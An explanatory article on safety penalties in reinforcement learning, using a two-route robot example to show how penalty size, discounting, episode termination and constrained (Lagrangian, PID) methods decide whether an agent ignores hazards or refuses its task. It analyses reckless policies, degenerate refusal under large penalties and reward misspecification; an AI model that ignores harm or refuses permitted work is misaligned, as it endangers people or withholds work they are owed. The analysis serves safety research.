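# Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning and Policies That Ignore Danger

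## Rewards, penalties and the learning algorithms involved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have used the method for board games, robot control and self-driving cars. Some actions can cause damage, and engineers commonly discourage them by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever damage occurs, so that a single number reflects both the task and the danger. Whether the trained agent takes care depends on how large the penalty is relative to the reward for the task, and on whether the penalty affects training at all.

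### Two routes to a goal

Suppose a robot has to cross a partly hazardous floor to reach a goal. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, here the square it stands on. Each *action*, here a move to a neighbouring square, puts it in a new state and earns it a reward. An *episode* is one run, from the start until the robot reaches the goal or gives up. A *policy* is the robot's rule for acting, which either fixes one action for each state or gives each possible action a probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

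The robot receives +10 for reaching the goal and loses 0.5 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and has a 0.2 chance of harm, while a detour takes 10 steps and has a 0.02 chance. Harm subtracts P, the penalty weight, but the robot continues and still receives the +10. (If harm ended the episode, the robot would also lose the goal reward, which would amount to an extra penalty not included in P.) The robot can also refuse the task at the start, for a total of 0.

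The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. The four steps of a short trip reduce its return by 2, so the return is 8 without harm and 8 − P with harm. Harm happens on one short trip in five, so the average return, called the expected return, is 8 − 0.2P. The detour's expected return is 5 − 0.02P.

| Policy | What the robot does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | takes the short route through the hazard | 8 − 0.2P |
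| Careful | takes the detour | 5 − 0.02P |
| Refusing | stays where it is | 0 |

The names rest on the assumption that the designer wants the robot to reach the goal and considers six extra steps worth taking to reduce harm. If the harm were only a scuffed wheel, the short route would be sensible. Under that assumption, the reckless and the refusing policy are both degenerate, because either can score highest in training for some value of P while neglecting either the harm or the goal.

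Refusal also counts as a failure in the research literature. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments with a hidden score for safe and successful behaviour. An agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. The reward function also penalises idleness. Reaching the goal earns +50 in several of the environments, each step subtracts 1, and an episode can last 100 steps, so an agent that does nothing for a full episode receives −100. The robot in the two-route example receives no penalty for refusing, so refusal is more attractive there than in those gridworlds.

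The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives. The discounted return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. At γ = 1, rewards do not shrink and the table above still holds. At γ = 0.9, the +10 at the end of the detour shrinks to about 3.9, and the detour's total return before any penalty is only 0.62, against 5.57 for the short route. Discounting therefore favours the short route even when the penalty is unchanged.

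### How an actor-critic algorithm learns

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. An actor-critic algorithm does so with two learned parts, usually neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future return in one of two forms. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

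Training repeats a loop in which the agent first acts for a while with the current actor and records what happened. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action, in the simplest case by subtracting the critic's estimate for the state from the return that followed the action. It adjusts the actor to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. It also moves the critic's estimates towards the returns the agent got.

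If P is 30, the short route is worth 2 and the detour 4.4. If an untrained actor chooses each route half the time, an accurate critic would value the starting square at 3.2, so the true advantages are −1.2 for the short route and +1.2 for the detour. A single trip along the short route doesn't show its true advantage. Without harm the trip returns 8, an apparent advantage of +4.8, and with harm it returns −22, an apparent advantage of −25.2. On average, four short trips in five push the actor towards the hazard and the fifth pushes it away much harder, so it takes many trips for the average to settle near −1.2. A batch of ten short trips has about an 11 percent chance of containing no harm, and an update from such a batch favours the hazard.

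Many algorithms learn before an episode ends by adding the reward from one step to the critic's estimate for the next state and treating the sum as the return. This makes learning less noisy, but *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) points out that with a single step, a reward directly changes only the estimate for the action just before it. Estimates for earlier actions change only through later updates. If the harm comes on the third step of the short route, the penalty may take several rounds of updates to reach the choice that matters, two steps earlier. Counting several real rewards before adding the critic's estimate speeds this up.

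Algorithms also differ in whether they reuse past experience. On-policy algorithms learn from what the current policy has just done and then discard the data. Off-policy algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) write in *Soft Actor-Critic* that on-policy training tends to be more stable but needs new samples for each update, which adds up to a very large number on complex tasks. They add that reusing old data reduces the number of samples needed but makes neural networks harder to train reliably.

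### The algorithms that researchers compare

Three of the algorithms are on-policy. A2C (advantage actor-critic) runs several copies of the current policy in parallel for a few steps, then updates one actor and one critic using all the data they collected. It is the synchronous version of A3C, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016. A3C included a bonus for randomness, intended to keep the actor from settling too early on a poor policy.

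*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far a single update can move the policy, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The original version added up the rewards that followed each action and had no learned critic. Later implementations include one, so TRPO is now usually classed as an actor-critic method.

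PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets a similar effect with less computation by removing any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports an average score of 0.82 with a 20 percent limit and −0.39 with no limit on seven simulated robot tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

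The 2017 paper also explains why TRPO sets a hard limit on how much the policy can change, even though a penalty on large changes would have been closer to the theory. It is difficult to find one penalty coefficient that works across problems, or even from start to finish on one problem. That penalty is unrelated to danger, but designers of safety penalties have the same difficulty, and some of them also use a limit, in their case on harm, instead of a fixed penalty.

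DDPG, TD3 and SAC are off-policy algorithms, usually used for continuous actions such as steering angles or joint torques. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which has an actor that outputs one action for each state and a critic that estimates the value of any action. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, and random noise added to the actions makes the agent try alternatives.

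Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) found in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that DDPG's critic clearly overestimated returns on two simulated walking and hopping tasks. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the actions in the critics' training targets so that similar actions get similar values.

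SAC (soft actor-critic) also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, but its actor chooses actions partly at random. Its objective adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices. A number called the temperature sets the weight of that bonus relative to the reward.

Researchers often compare these methods with DQN (deep Q-network), which has no actor. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network to estimate Q for every action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random one. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer. A later version added a second, frozen copy of the network to compute the training targets, which keeps them from shifting with every update, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. DQN suits problems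 with few actions because it has to compare them all. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with seven joints, where even three settings per joint make 2,187 combinations.

In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, a penalty in the reward reaches the actor only through the critic, so if the critic's estimates do not reflect a hazard, they will steer the actor into it. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic gives a bad action a high value and the next policy update reinforces that action. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates is meant to weaken this loop. The researchers prefer underestimates because a policy avoids actions with low estimated values, so these errors spread less. They also expect the rule to lead to "safer policy updates", but "safer" here refers to steadier learning rather than avoiding hazards. If neither critic's estimates reflect a hazard,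 taking the lower one will not correct the error.

A replay buffer can both help and hinder learning from rare accidents. A stored accident can feed many updates, whereas an on-policy learner would use it briefly and discard it. But the 2013 version of DQN sampled uniformly from its buffer, where a rare accident would be one entry among a million, and overwrote the oldest entries. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this gives important transitions no special treatment.

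Some algorithms change the size of the penalty before they learn from it. In the same Atari experiments, every positive reward became +1 and every negative reward became −1 during training, because scores vary so much from game to game. The researchers noted that their agent could not then tell large rewards from small ones. For the two-route robot, this clipping would turn both an ordinary step, at −0.5, and a step with harm, at −0.5 − P, into −1, so P would have no effect, whatever its value, as long as the harm came before the final step. The short route would then return −2 and the detour −8, and the best policy would be to refuse. DQN does not require clipping, which was chosen for the Atari games, but anyone who copies the settings along with the algorithm gets a different objective from the one they wrote.

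SAC has a milder version of the problem. Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied all the rewards in a simulated walking task by different constants, which would not change the best policy if there were no entropy bonus. With small rewards, the policy stayed close to random. With large rewards, it learned quickly but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions because it explored too little. They did not test a safety penalty, but a large P also widens the range of rewards, so it may well sometimes have a similar effect.

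### A faulty objective or faulty learning

Suppose the robot has finished training and takes the short route across the hazard. If P is 10, the short route is worth 6 and the detour 4.8, so the robot has learned the policy that the reward function favours, and the fault is in the objective. If P is 30, the short route is worth 2 and the detour 4.4, so the objective favours the careful policy and the algorithm has failed to find it. The robot's behaviour looks the same in both cases, so we need to ask separately whether the objective favours ignoring the hazard and whether the algorithm finds the policy that the objective favours.

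Leike and colleagues made much the same distinction in 2017. Each of their gridworlds has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want. They call it a specification problem when the two functions differ. In one example, the agent can push a box into a spot where it can't be retrieved. The performance function deducts 5 or 10 points for this, but the reward function deducts nothing. If the two functions are identical, they call it a robustness problem, and any poor performance is due to the agent's learning alone. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these environments and classifies Island Navigation, a task in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, as a robustness problem.

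The match with the two questions is imperfect, because a reward function can penalize the right kind of harm too lightly, as with P at 10. The objective is then at fault even though the designer remembered the hazard.

In a case as small as the two routes, the two faults can be distinguished by comparing the average training reward of the trained policy with that of a known careful policy. If the reckless trained policy scores higher, the objective is at fault, and if it scores lower, the learning is. The test needs enough episodes for harm to occur at close to its true rate. It also needs a careful policy for comparison, which may not exist yet for a real robot or car. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A larger P corrects an objective that penalizes harm too little, but it may do little for an algorithm that has hardly ever sampled the detour, and it brings the policy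 closer to refusal.

Discounting can make it hard to tell whether the objective or the learning algorithm is at fault. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues apply no discount, but the agents they trained in them did, as "an optimization trick". Suppose the robot, again with P at 30, is trained with γ = 0.9, and any harm comes on the second step of either route. The short route is now worth about 0.17 and the detour about 0.08. An algorithm that maximises this discounted return perfectly sends the robot through the hazard, although the undiscounted return favours the detour by 4.4 to 2. Someone who looks only at the undiscounted scores would blame the learning, but the robot takes the short route because the discount factor changed the objective.

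## Theory: how large a penalty must be before avoiding a hazard pays

If the robot crosses the hazard because crossing yields more reward, the designer has to raise the penalty P and needs to know by how much. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent that must reach a target among obstacles may move recklessly if the penalty for collisions is small, and may hardly explore if it is large. For the two routes, a little algebra gives lower and upper limits on P.

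### The threshold

The short route returns 8 − 0.2P on average and the detour 5 − 0.02P. Leaving the penalty aside, the short route earns 3 more, and it carries 0.18 more risk of harm. The detour becomes the better choice once 0.18P exceeds 3, which happens when P is about 16.7. In general, the penalty has to exceed

P* = (extra return from the risky route) / (extra probability of harm on the risky route),

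where the return in the numerator leaves out the penalty itself. (Similar arithmetic gives a reward function's indifference point, the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good. For a short trip at P = 30 it is 8/30, or about 27 percent.)

The penalty P also has an upper limit. The detour earns 5 points but still carries a 0.02 risk, so at P = 250 the expected penalty cancels those points. Above 250, refusing both routes is better than taking either. Taking the detour is therefore the best policy only when P is between 16.7 and 250.

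The robot reaches the goal by either route, so the goal reward cancels out of the difference between them. Comparing the penalty with that reward therefore doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough. Changing one feature of the example at a time shows which features affect the penalty needed.

| Change to the example | Values of P for which the detour is best |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 to 250 |
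| Goal reward of 100 instead of 10 | 16.7 to 4,750 |
| Both risks a hundred times smaller | 1,667 to 25,000 |
| Step cost of 1 instead of 0.5 | None |

A penalty lowers the average return only in proportion to how often harm occurs, so rare harm needs a large penalty. With a goal reward of 100, a penalty of 20 is enough, although it is only a fifth of the goal reward. With the original goal reward and the smaller risks, even a penalty of 1,000 is too small, at a hundred times the goal reward. Combining rare harm with a large penalty also makes learning harder. With a risk of 0.002 per short trip, a batch of ten trips has a 98 percent chance of containing no harm, and the few trips that do contain it bring a very large negative reward.

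Raising the goal reward from 10 to 100 does not change which route the robot chooses, but it makes the robot much less likely to refuse the task. If a robot refuses, its designer may therefore do better to raise the goal reward than to cut the penalty.

In the last row of the table, the step cost is 1, so the detour's ten steps use up the whole goal reward and any risk makes the detour worse than refusing. The robot takes the short route for P below 30 and refuses for P above 30. A careful route can be best for some P only if it earns more task reward per unit of risk than the risky route. In the original example, the detour earns 5/0.02 = 250 per unit of risk and the short route earns 8/0.2 = 40. With the higher step cost, these figures fall to 0 and 30. If a robot switches directly from the risky route to refusing as P rises, the task rewards may need fixing.

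When harm is certain on one route and impossible on the other, the denominator is 1 and only the length of the detour matters. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) applies this to deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. A step through a forbidden region costs a fixed multiple of an ordinary step, and that multiple is the number of extra steps the agent will take to stay out. For the robot, six extra steps at 0.5 each cost 3, so any penalty above 3 is enough. To work throughout the environment, the multiple must be at least the length of the longest route the agent might need, where each route is the shortest one that avoids bad regions as far as possible. Leahy and colleagues rank harms by applying the multiple again for each worse kind. With a step cost of 0.1 and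 a multiple of 50, a step through a bad region costs 5, a step through a worse one costs 250, and ending in the worst place costs 12,500. They add that a smaller multiple often works in practice.

*The Oversight Game* has a formula for uncertain harm that resembles P*. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI agent that can ask for oversight and a person who can provide it, both at a cost. The penalty for a violation has to exceed

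(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)η),

where η is a probability of violation that every unsafe policy reaches or exceeds. Dividing the costs by 1 − γ gives the discounted cost of paying for oversight at every step forever, which is the most that safety could cost. If the two costs add up to 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the penalty must exceed 1,000 when η is 0.1, and 100,000 when η is 0.001.

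### When harm ends the episode

So far the robot has carried on after coming to harm. Suppose instead that harm strikes halfway along either route and ends the episode. A short trip with harm then returns −1 − P, because the robot has paid for two steps and never reaches the goal. The expected return of the short route becomes

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−1 − P) = 6.2 − 0.2P.

The same calculation gives 4.85 − 0.02P for the detour. The short route's advantage at P = 0 shrinks from 3 to 1.35, and the threshold falls from 16.7 to 7.5, because a short trip that ends in harm loses 9 points of task reward in addition to P. The size of the goal reward now also affects which route is better. If the goal were worth 100, the detour would be better even at P = 0.

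A reward for each step survived works the same way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) tested their method on simulated robots that must move forward without falling over. Three of the standard tasks include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step before the robot falls. The researchers removed the bonus so that the task reward would not already encode the safety goal.

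Ending the episode when the robot enters a hazard can also make entering it the better choice. Suppose the robot has strayed 100 steps from the goal. Continuing to the goal brings 50 in step penalties and a reward of 10, for a total of −40, whereas entering the hazard ends the episode with a penalty of P. Unless P exceeds about 40, the robot gets a higher return by entering the hazard.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example with four states. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either the goal, two moves away, or an unsafe state, one move away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy is to go straight there. That penalty has to exceed 2 before the agent heads for the goal. If the last move towards the goal sometimes fails and has to be repeated, the penalty must be larger still, because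 reaching the goal then takes more than two moves on average.

When hitting a hazard ends the episode, the agent doesn't receive the reward it would have collected afterward. If that reward is positive, a smaller penalty is enough to make avoiding the hazard worthwhile, but the penalty must be larger if the reward is negative. A penalty that worked in one environment can therefore fail in another where the hazard and its risks are identical but the rewards for the remaining steps are more negative.

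### When harm comes late

Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives long after the action responsible for it. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, of its full size. If a shortcut earns 3 points immediately and adds a 0.18 risk of harm 200 steps later, the penalty must exceed about 124 points to make avoiding the shortcut worthwhile, compared with 16.7 without discounting. At γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 20.

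Discounting also shrinks late rewards, so its effect on the threshold depends on when both the rewards and the penalties arrive. For the two-route robot at γ = 0.9, with any harm on the second step, the short route is worth 5.57 − 0.18P and the detour 0.62 − 0.018P. The detour is better than the short route when P is above about 30.6, but refusing is better than the detour when P is above about 34.3. Without discounting, the detour is the best choice for P between 16.7 and 250. A designer searching for P by trial and error could easily miss the much narrower discounted range.

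### Penalties that suffice for a whole environment

These calculations require the return and risk of each route, which a designer rarely knows in advance. Several groups have looked for a penalty that is large enough in every state, given a few facts about the environment as a whole.

Thomas and colleagues start from the fact that an accident can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car some metres from a pedestrian may already be moving too fast to stop in time. They assume that once an accident is unavoidable, it happens within H steps, whatever the agent does. In their model, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a penalty of C at every step.

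Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest task rewards per step. An action that makes an accident unavoidable can earn at most r_max for H steps, followed by −C forever, so its discounted return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid accidents forever. Its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ), even if the agent earns the lowest reward at every step. The safe action is certain to be better if C is large enough to push the upper bound for the unsafe action below this figure. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

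C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10 and about 1.73 when H is 100. Losing C at every step forever is equivalent to a one-time penalty of C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6 and 173 in these two cases, and these are the figures to compare with P. At γ = 0.9 and H = 100, the one-time penalty is about 376,000. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it compares the best possible path to an accident with the worst possible safe path, and most tasks would need a smaller penalty.

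The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a designer who can specify which states are unsafe. The designer chooses the rewards and the discount factor, but the environment determines H. Thomas and colleagues set it to 10 in their experiments. Their agent learned a model of its surroundings, used it to simulate short stretches of the future, and recalculated C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, it earned at least as much reward as several rival safety methods, with far fewer violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed learning of the task. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and uses it to cap the critic's estimates for unsafe or unfamiliar actions.

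An appendix by Thomas and colleagues sketches a version of the argument for cases where harm is a matter of chance. An action counts as safe if the agent can then keep its eventual risk below a level p, and any other action leads to harm within H steps with a probability of at least q. The formula for C then divides by qγ^H − p, which has the same role as the extra probability of harm in P*. The appendix also states that q cannot be larger than p. In that case the divisor is negative, and with a positive r_max no penalty is large enough to satisfy the condition. The formula is usable only where there is a clear gap between safe and unsafe actions. The two routes have such a gap, because a p of 0.05 separates them and q can be 0.2.

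*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for a penalty that the agent receives once, when it fails. It also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that an agent which can no longer avoid failure will fail within some maximum time T. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much reward as any policy that avoids failure. The minimum penalty depends on how much reward the agent can collect on its way to failure and on the value of the worst state from which it can still stay safe. The formula divides by γ^T, so the penalty must be very large if failure can take a long time and the agent discounts future reward heavily.

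One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time while it drives towards the far end, earns 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near end, and breaks when it hits the ground. With the shelf length, speed and discounting they use in their plots, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five. They conclude that when one failure leads to another, it's better to penalise the first, which here would be leaving the shelf.

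In a simulated satellite task, the minimum penalty depends heavily on the task reward. The satellite fails if it hits the planet or drifts out of radio range, and γ is 0.6 throughout. If the only reward is 1 for resting at the right orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If the satellite receives 1 whenever it is near the right height, at any speed, the minimum rises to 111, because it can collect reward while passing through that height on the way to failure. If the reward function instead subtracts 1 for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster, the minimum is 136. The task rewards are similar in size in all three cases, so the penalty-to-reward ratio would again have been a poor guide.

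Massiani and colleagues concede that a designer often can't obtain the inputs to their formula. To find the value of the worst safe state, for instance, the designer would need to know which states are safe and how well the best policy does in them, which is most of what the agent has to learn.

A weaker guarantee applies to algorithms such as SAC, which reward randomness. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that the optimal policy then gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty removes the danger entirely. A large enough penalty can still bring the probability of each dangerous action below any level the designer chooses. Above a finite threshold, the policy's most probable action is also safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training will avoid failure. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature (the weight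 on randomness), because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty. The temperature can also produce a refusing policy. With a penalty of 500 and higher temperatures, a simulated one-legged robot sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright instead of hopping forward.

The "minmax" penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues allows for chance from the start. It applies to undiscounted tasks in which unsafe states end the episode, and it defines a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. Its size is

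(r_max − r_min) × D/K,

or the size of the lowest ordinary reward if that is a larger penalty. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time that any policy which eventually finishes takes to end an episode, from any state. K, the controllability (C in the paper), measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, one takes the state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as chance takes over. D/K thus combines the longest possible detour with the smallest possible reduction in risk, which again gives P* with worst-case values.

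Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any penalty larger than the minmax penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and that any smaller one makes every optimal policy unsafe. The claim about smaller penalties is too strong. In the two-route example, if harm ends the episode midway and the robot cannot refuse, the rewards per step run from −0.5 to 9.5, D is 9.9 and K is 0.18, so the minmax penalty is 550. Yet the robot takes the safer route at any P above 7.5. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but in this case it is more than seventy times the necessary one.

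Calculating D and K exactly would require knowing the finishing time and risk of every policy that finishes. The practical algorithm therefore treats K as 1 and sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values that the critic has estimated so far. This penalty starts at zero, and the algorithm applies the current estimate whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. The researchers also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small gridworld with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties left the agent unsafe and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. The estimate grew when the researchers made the environment more random.

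They then tested the method on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles, in a version of the task where a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Plain TRPO and two algorithms that place a limit on harm kept colliding, which cut their episodes short. TRPO with the estimated penalty collided far less often and still reached its goals, although it earned less for moving towards them. This is good evidence that −1 was too small for plain TRPO. It doesn't show that the formula finds a better penalty than a designer would by trying a few larger numbers, because they didn't test any.

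### The case for an enormous penalty

A designer who can't calculate the threshold might choose a penalty large enough to be sure of exceeding it. This choice has some theoretical support. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that every penalty above the minimum gives the same optimal behaviour from any state where the agent can still avoid failure. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason under a limit on worst-case cost, lets the penalty go to infinity. If the best policy's value stays finite as the penalty grows, its chance of exceeding the cost limit must be zero.

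The argument assumes that some policy can do the task without risk. *The Weakest Link* notes that if no policy can meet the constraint, every policy receives an infinite penalty and the method breaks down. The paper suggests setting the limit from costs that an existing model has already achieved on correct answers, which ensures that at least one policy can meet it. In the two-route example, both routes carry some risk and the robot can be certain of avoiding harm only by staying put, so any P above 250 makes refusal optimal. A large enough penalty also makes it optimal for a car to stay still if moving always carries some chance of a collision, unless standing still is also penalized. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to make the optimal policy worse when no policy can rule out failure.

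Even a penalty well inside the right range can cause refusal during training. At P = 30 the careful policy is the best available, with a value of 4.4, but an untrained robot doesn't follow it. If the robot comes to harm in half its attempts and seldom reaches the goal, its expected return is about −15 per attempt. Refusing returns 0, so the actor shifts towards refusing. A robot that nearly always refuses gets almost no experience of the detour, so the critic's low estimate of attempts goes uncorrected.

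In this example, no fixed penalty avoids this problem. Suppose the untrained robot reaches the goal in four steps every time, which is the best it could do apart from the harm. If it causes harm in half its attempts, its average return is 8 − 0.5P. That is above zero only if P is below 16, but the detour beats the short route only if P is above 16.7. At P = 10,000, the robot would have to bring its rate of harm below 0.08 percent before trying gave a higher average return than refusing. Experiments with high penalties have produced the same kind of refusal.

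A large penalty also makes returns noisier. At P = 30, the detour's return averages 4.4 with a standard deviation of about 4.2. At P = 200, the detour is still the best policy, but its return averages 1 with a standard deviation of 28, and the robot would need nearly 800 trips to bring the standard error down to 1, which is still as large as the average itself. Massiani and colleagues warned in 2025 that although the theory suggests setting the penalty as high as possible, too high a penalty may make training numerically unstable when it relies on learned value estimates, such as those of neural-network critics. Their earlier work recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough, so the designer still has to find that threshold.

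One solution is to change the penalty during training. Leahy and colleagues found that their penalties made it harder for training to converge, partly because the agent's early rewards were so negative. In the experiments that used neural networks, they added the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals, so attempts no longer looked hopeless when the penalties began. This suits a simulator, where early accidents do no harm, but would be a bad idea on a machine that can hurt someone while it learns.

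Another option is to penalize idleness, as the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues do. If the robot lost 0.5 for each of 100 idle steps, refusing would return −50. Its clumsy early attempts, at −15, would then score higher than refusing, and refusal would become optimal only above P = 2,750. But if harm ends the episode, it also ends the idleness penalty. A robot that has not yet found the goal then loses less by entering the hazard than by waiting, unless P exceeds about 50.

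## Theory: replacing the fixed penalty with a constraint

A designer who can't calculate a good penalty may still know how much harm is acceptable. For the two-route robot, that might be 0.05 harms per episode, or one harm in twenty trips. Constrained reinforcement learning uses this figure as a limit, and training adjusts the penalty until the robot's rate of harm meets it.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

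The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which researchers generally cite Eitan Altman's 1999 work. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost function, which counts harm separately from reward, and a cost limit, d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem as finding the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π), among those whose expected cost, J_C(π), is at most d.

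Their definition discounts costs as well as rewards, so later harms count for less and the limit d is harder to interpret. When episodes have a fixed length, the designer can instead limit the undiscounted count of harms per episode. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) did this in its experiments.

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to combine return and cost in a single score, the Lagrangian:

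L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost, like P. The term λd is the same for every policy, so at any given λ the best policy is the one that a fixed penalty of that size would produce. The difference is that training keeps changing λ, in a loop of three steps:

1. Improve the policy for a while, using reward minus λ times cost as the reward.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost per episode.
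3. Replace λ with λ + η(cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative.

The learning rate η sets how fast λ moves. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, lists versions of this loop for TRPO, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. According to the guide, η and the starting value of λ still need tuning. The PPO version trains a cost critic alongside the usual critic. Stooke and colleagues also use separate critics, because λ may change rapidly and a single critic for the combined reward would have to relearn its estimates each time.

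### The two routes under a limit

Suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 10, and the robot always takes whichever route is better at the current λ. It starts with the short route, whose cost of 0.2 exceeds the limit by 0.15, so each round raises λ by 1.5. After twelve rounds λ reaches 18, which is above the threshold of 16.7, and the robot switches to the detour. The detour's cost of 0.02 is 0.03 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 per round. After five rounds λ is down to 16.5 and the robot takes the short route again, which brings λ back to 18. The cycle repeats, with five rounds on the detour for each round on the short route.

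Over a full cycle the cost averages 0.05, exactly the limit, but no single round has that cost. The multiplier oscillates around 16.7, where the two routes are equally good, and a smaller η would keep it closer to that value. A fixed penalty can't produce a cost of 0.05 either. Any penalty below 16.7 gives a cost of 0.2, and any penalty between 16.7 and 250 gives 0.02. For an expected cost of exactly 0.05, a robot choosing between the two routes has to pick at random, taking the short one with probability 1/6. Its expected return, before any penalty, is then 5.5, compared with 5 if it always takes the detour.

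This mixture is optimal in the constrained problem because harm below the limit carries no penalty. That makes sense if the harm is wear on the wheels. But if the hazard could injure someone, few designers would want a robot to cross it on every sixth trip just because the harm stays below the limit.

### Overshoot and damping

In practice, the policy takes time to switch routes. During that delay, λ keeps climbing past the required level, and later it falls too far. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows a run in which a multiplier crossed its threshold after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillating costs in most of the simulated-robot tasks they tried.

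They explain the problem in terms of control engineering. Under the plain rule, λ is a running total of past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. The total goes on growing until the cost drops below the limit, so the penalty is at its largest just when the policy has finally complied. Stooke and colleagues replace the rule with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = K_P × (cost − d) + K_I × (running total of cost − d) + K_D × (latest rise in cost),

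again with a floor of zero. The proportional term responds to the present excess and drops away as soon as the excess does. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit, and ignores falls in cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the plain rule.

When training steps are small, the policy's parameters move like a weight on a spring. The running total pulls them towards the limit, and the proportional term acts as friction. Without that term, how quickly the swings die out depends on the curvature of the reward and cost functions. The two-route robot has no such curvature if the actor directly adjusts q, the probability of taking the short route, because return and cost are both linear in q. Under the plain rule, q and λ therefore keep circling around 1/6 and 16.7. With the proportional term, they spiral in to those values. In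 the researchers' experiments, the term removed most of the swings.

When harm is rare, the controller's cost measurements are noisy. A batch of ten trips along the detour has an 82 percent chance of containing no harm, and otherwise its measured cost is at least 0.1, twice the limit. A strong proportional term would react to each accident as if the policy had changed. Stooke and colleagues smooth the measurements for the proportional and derivative terms to reduce this kind of noise.

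### Why the right multiplier can give the wrong policy

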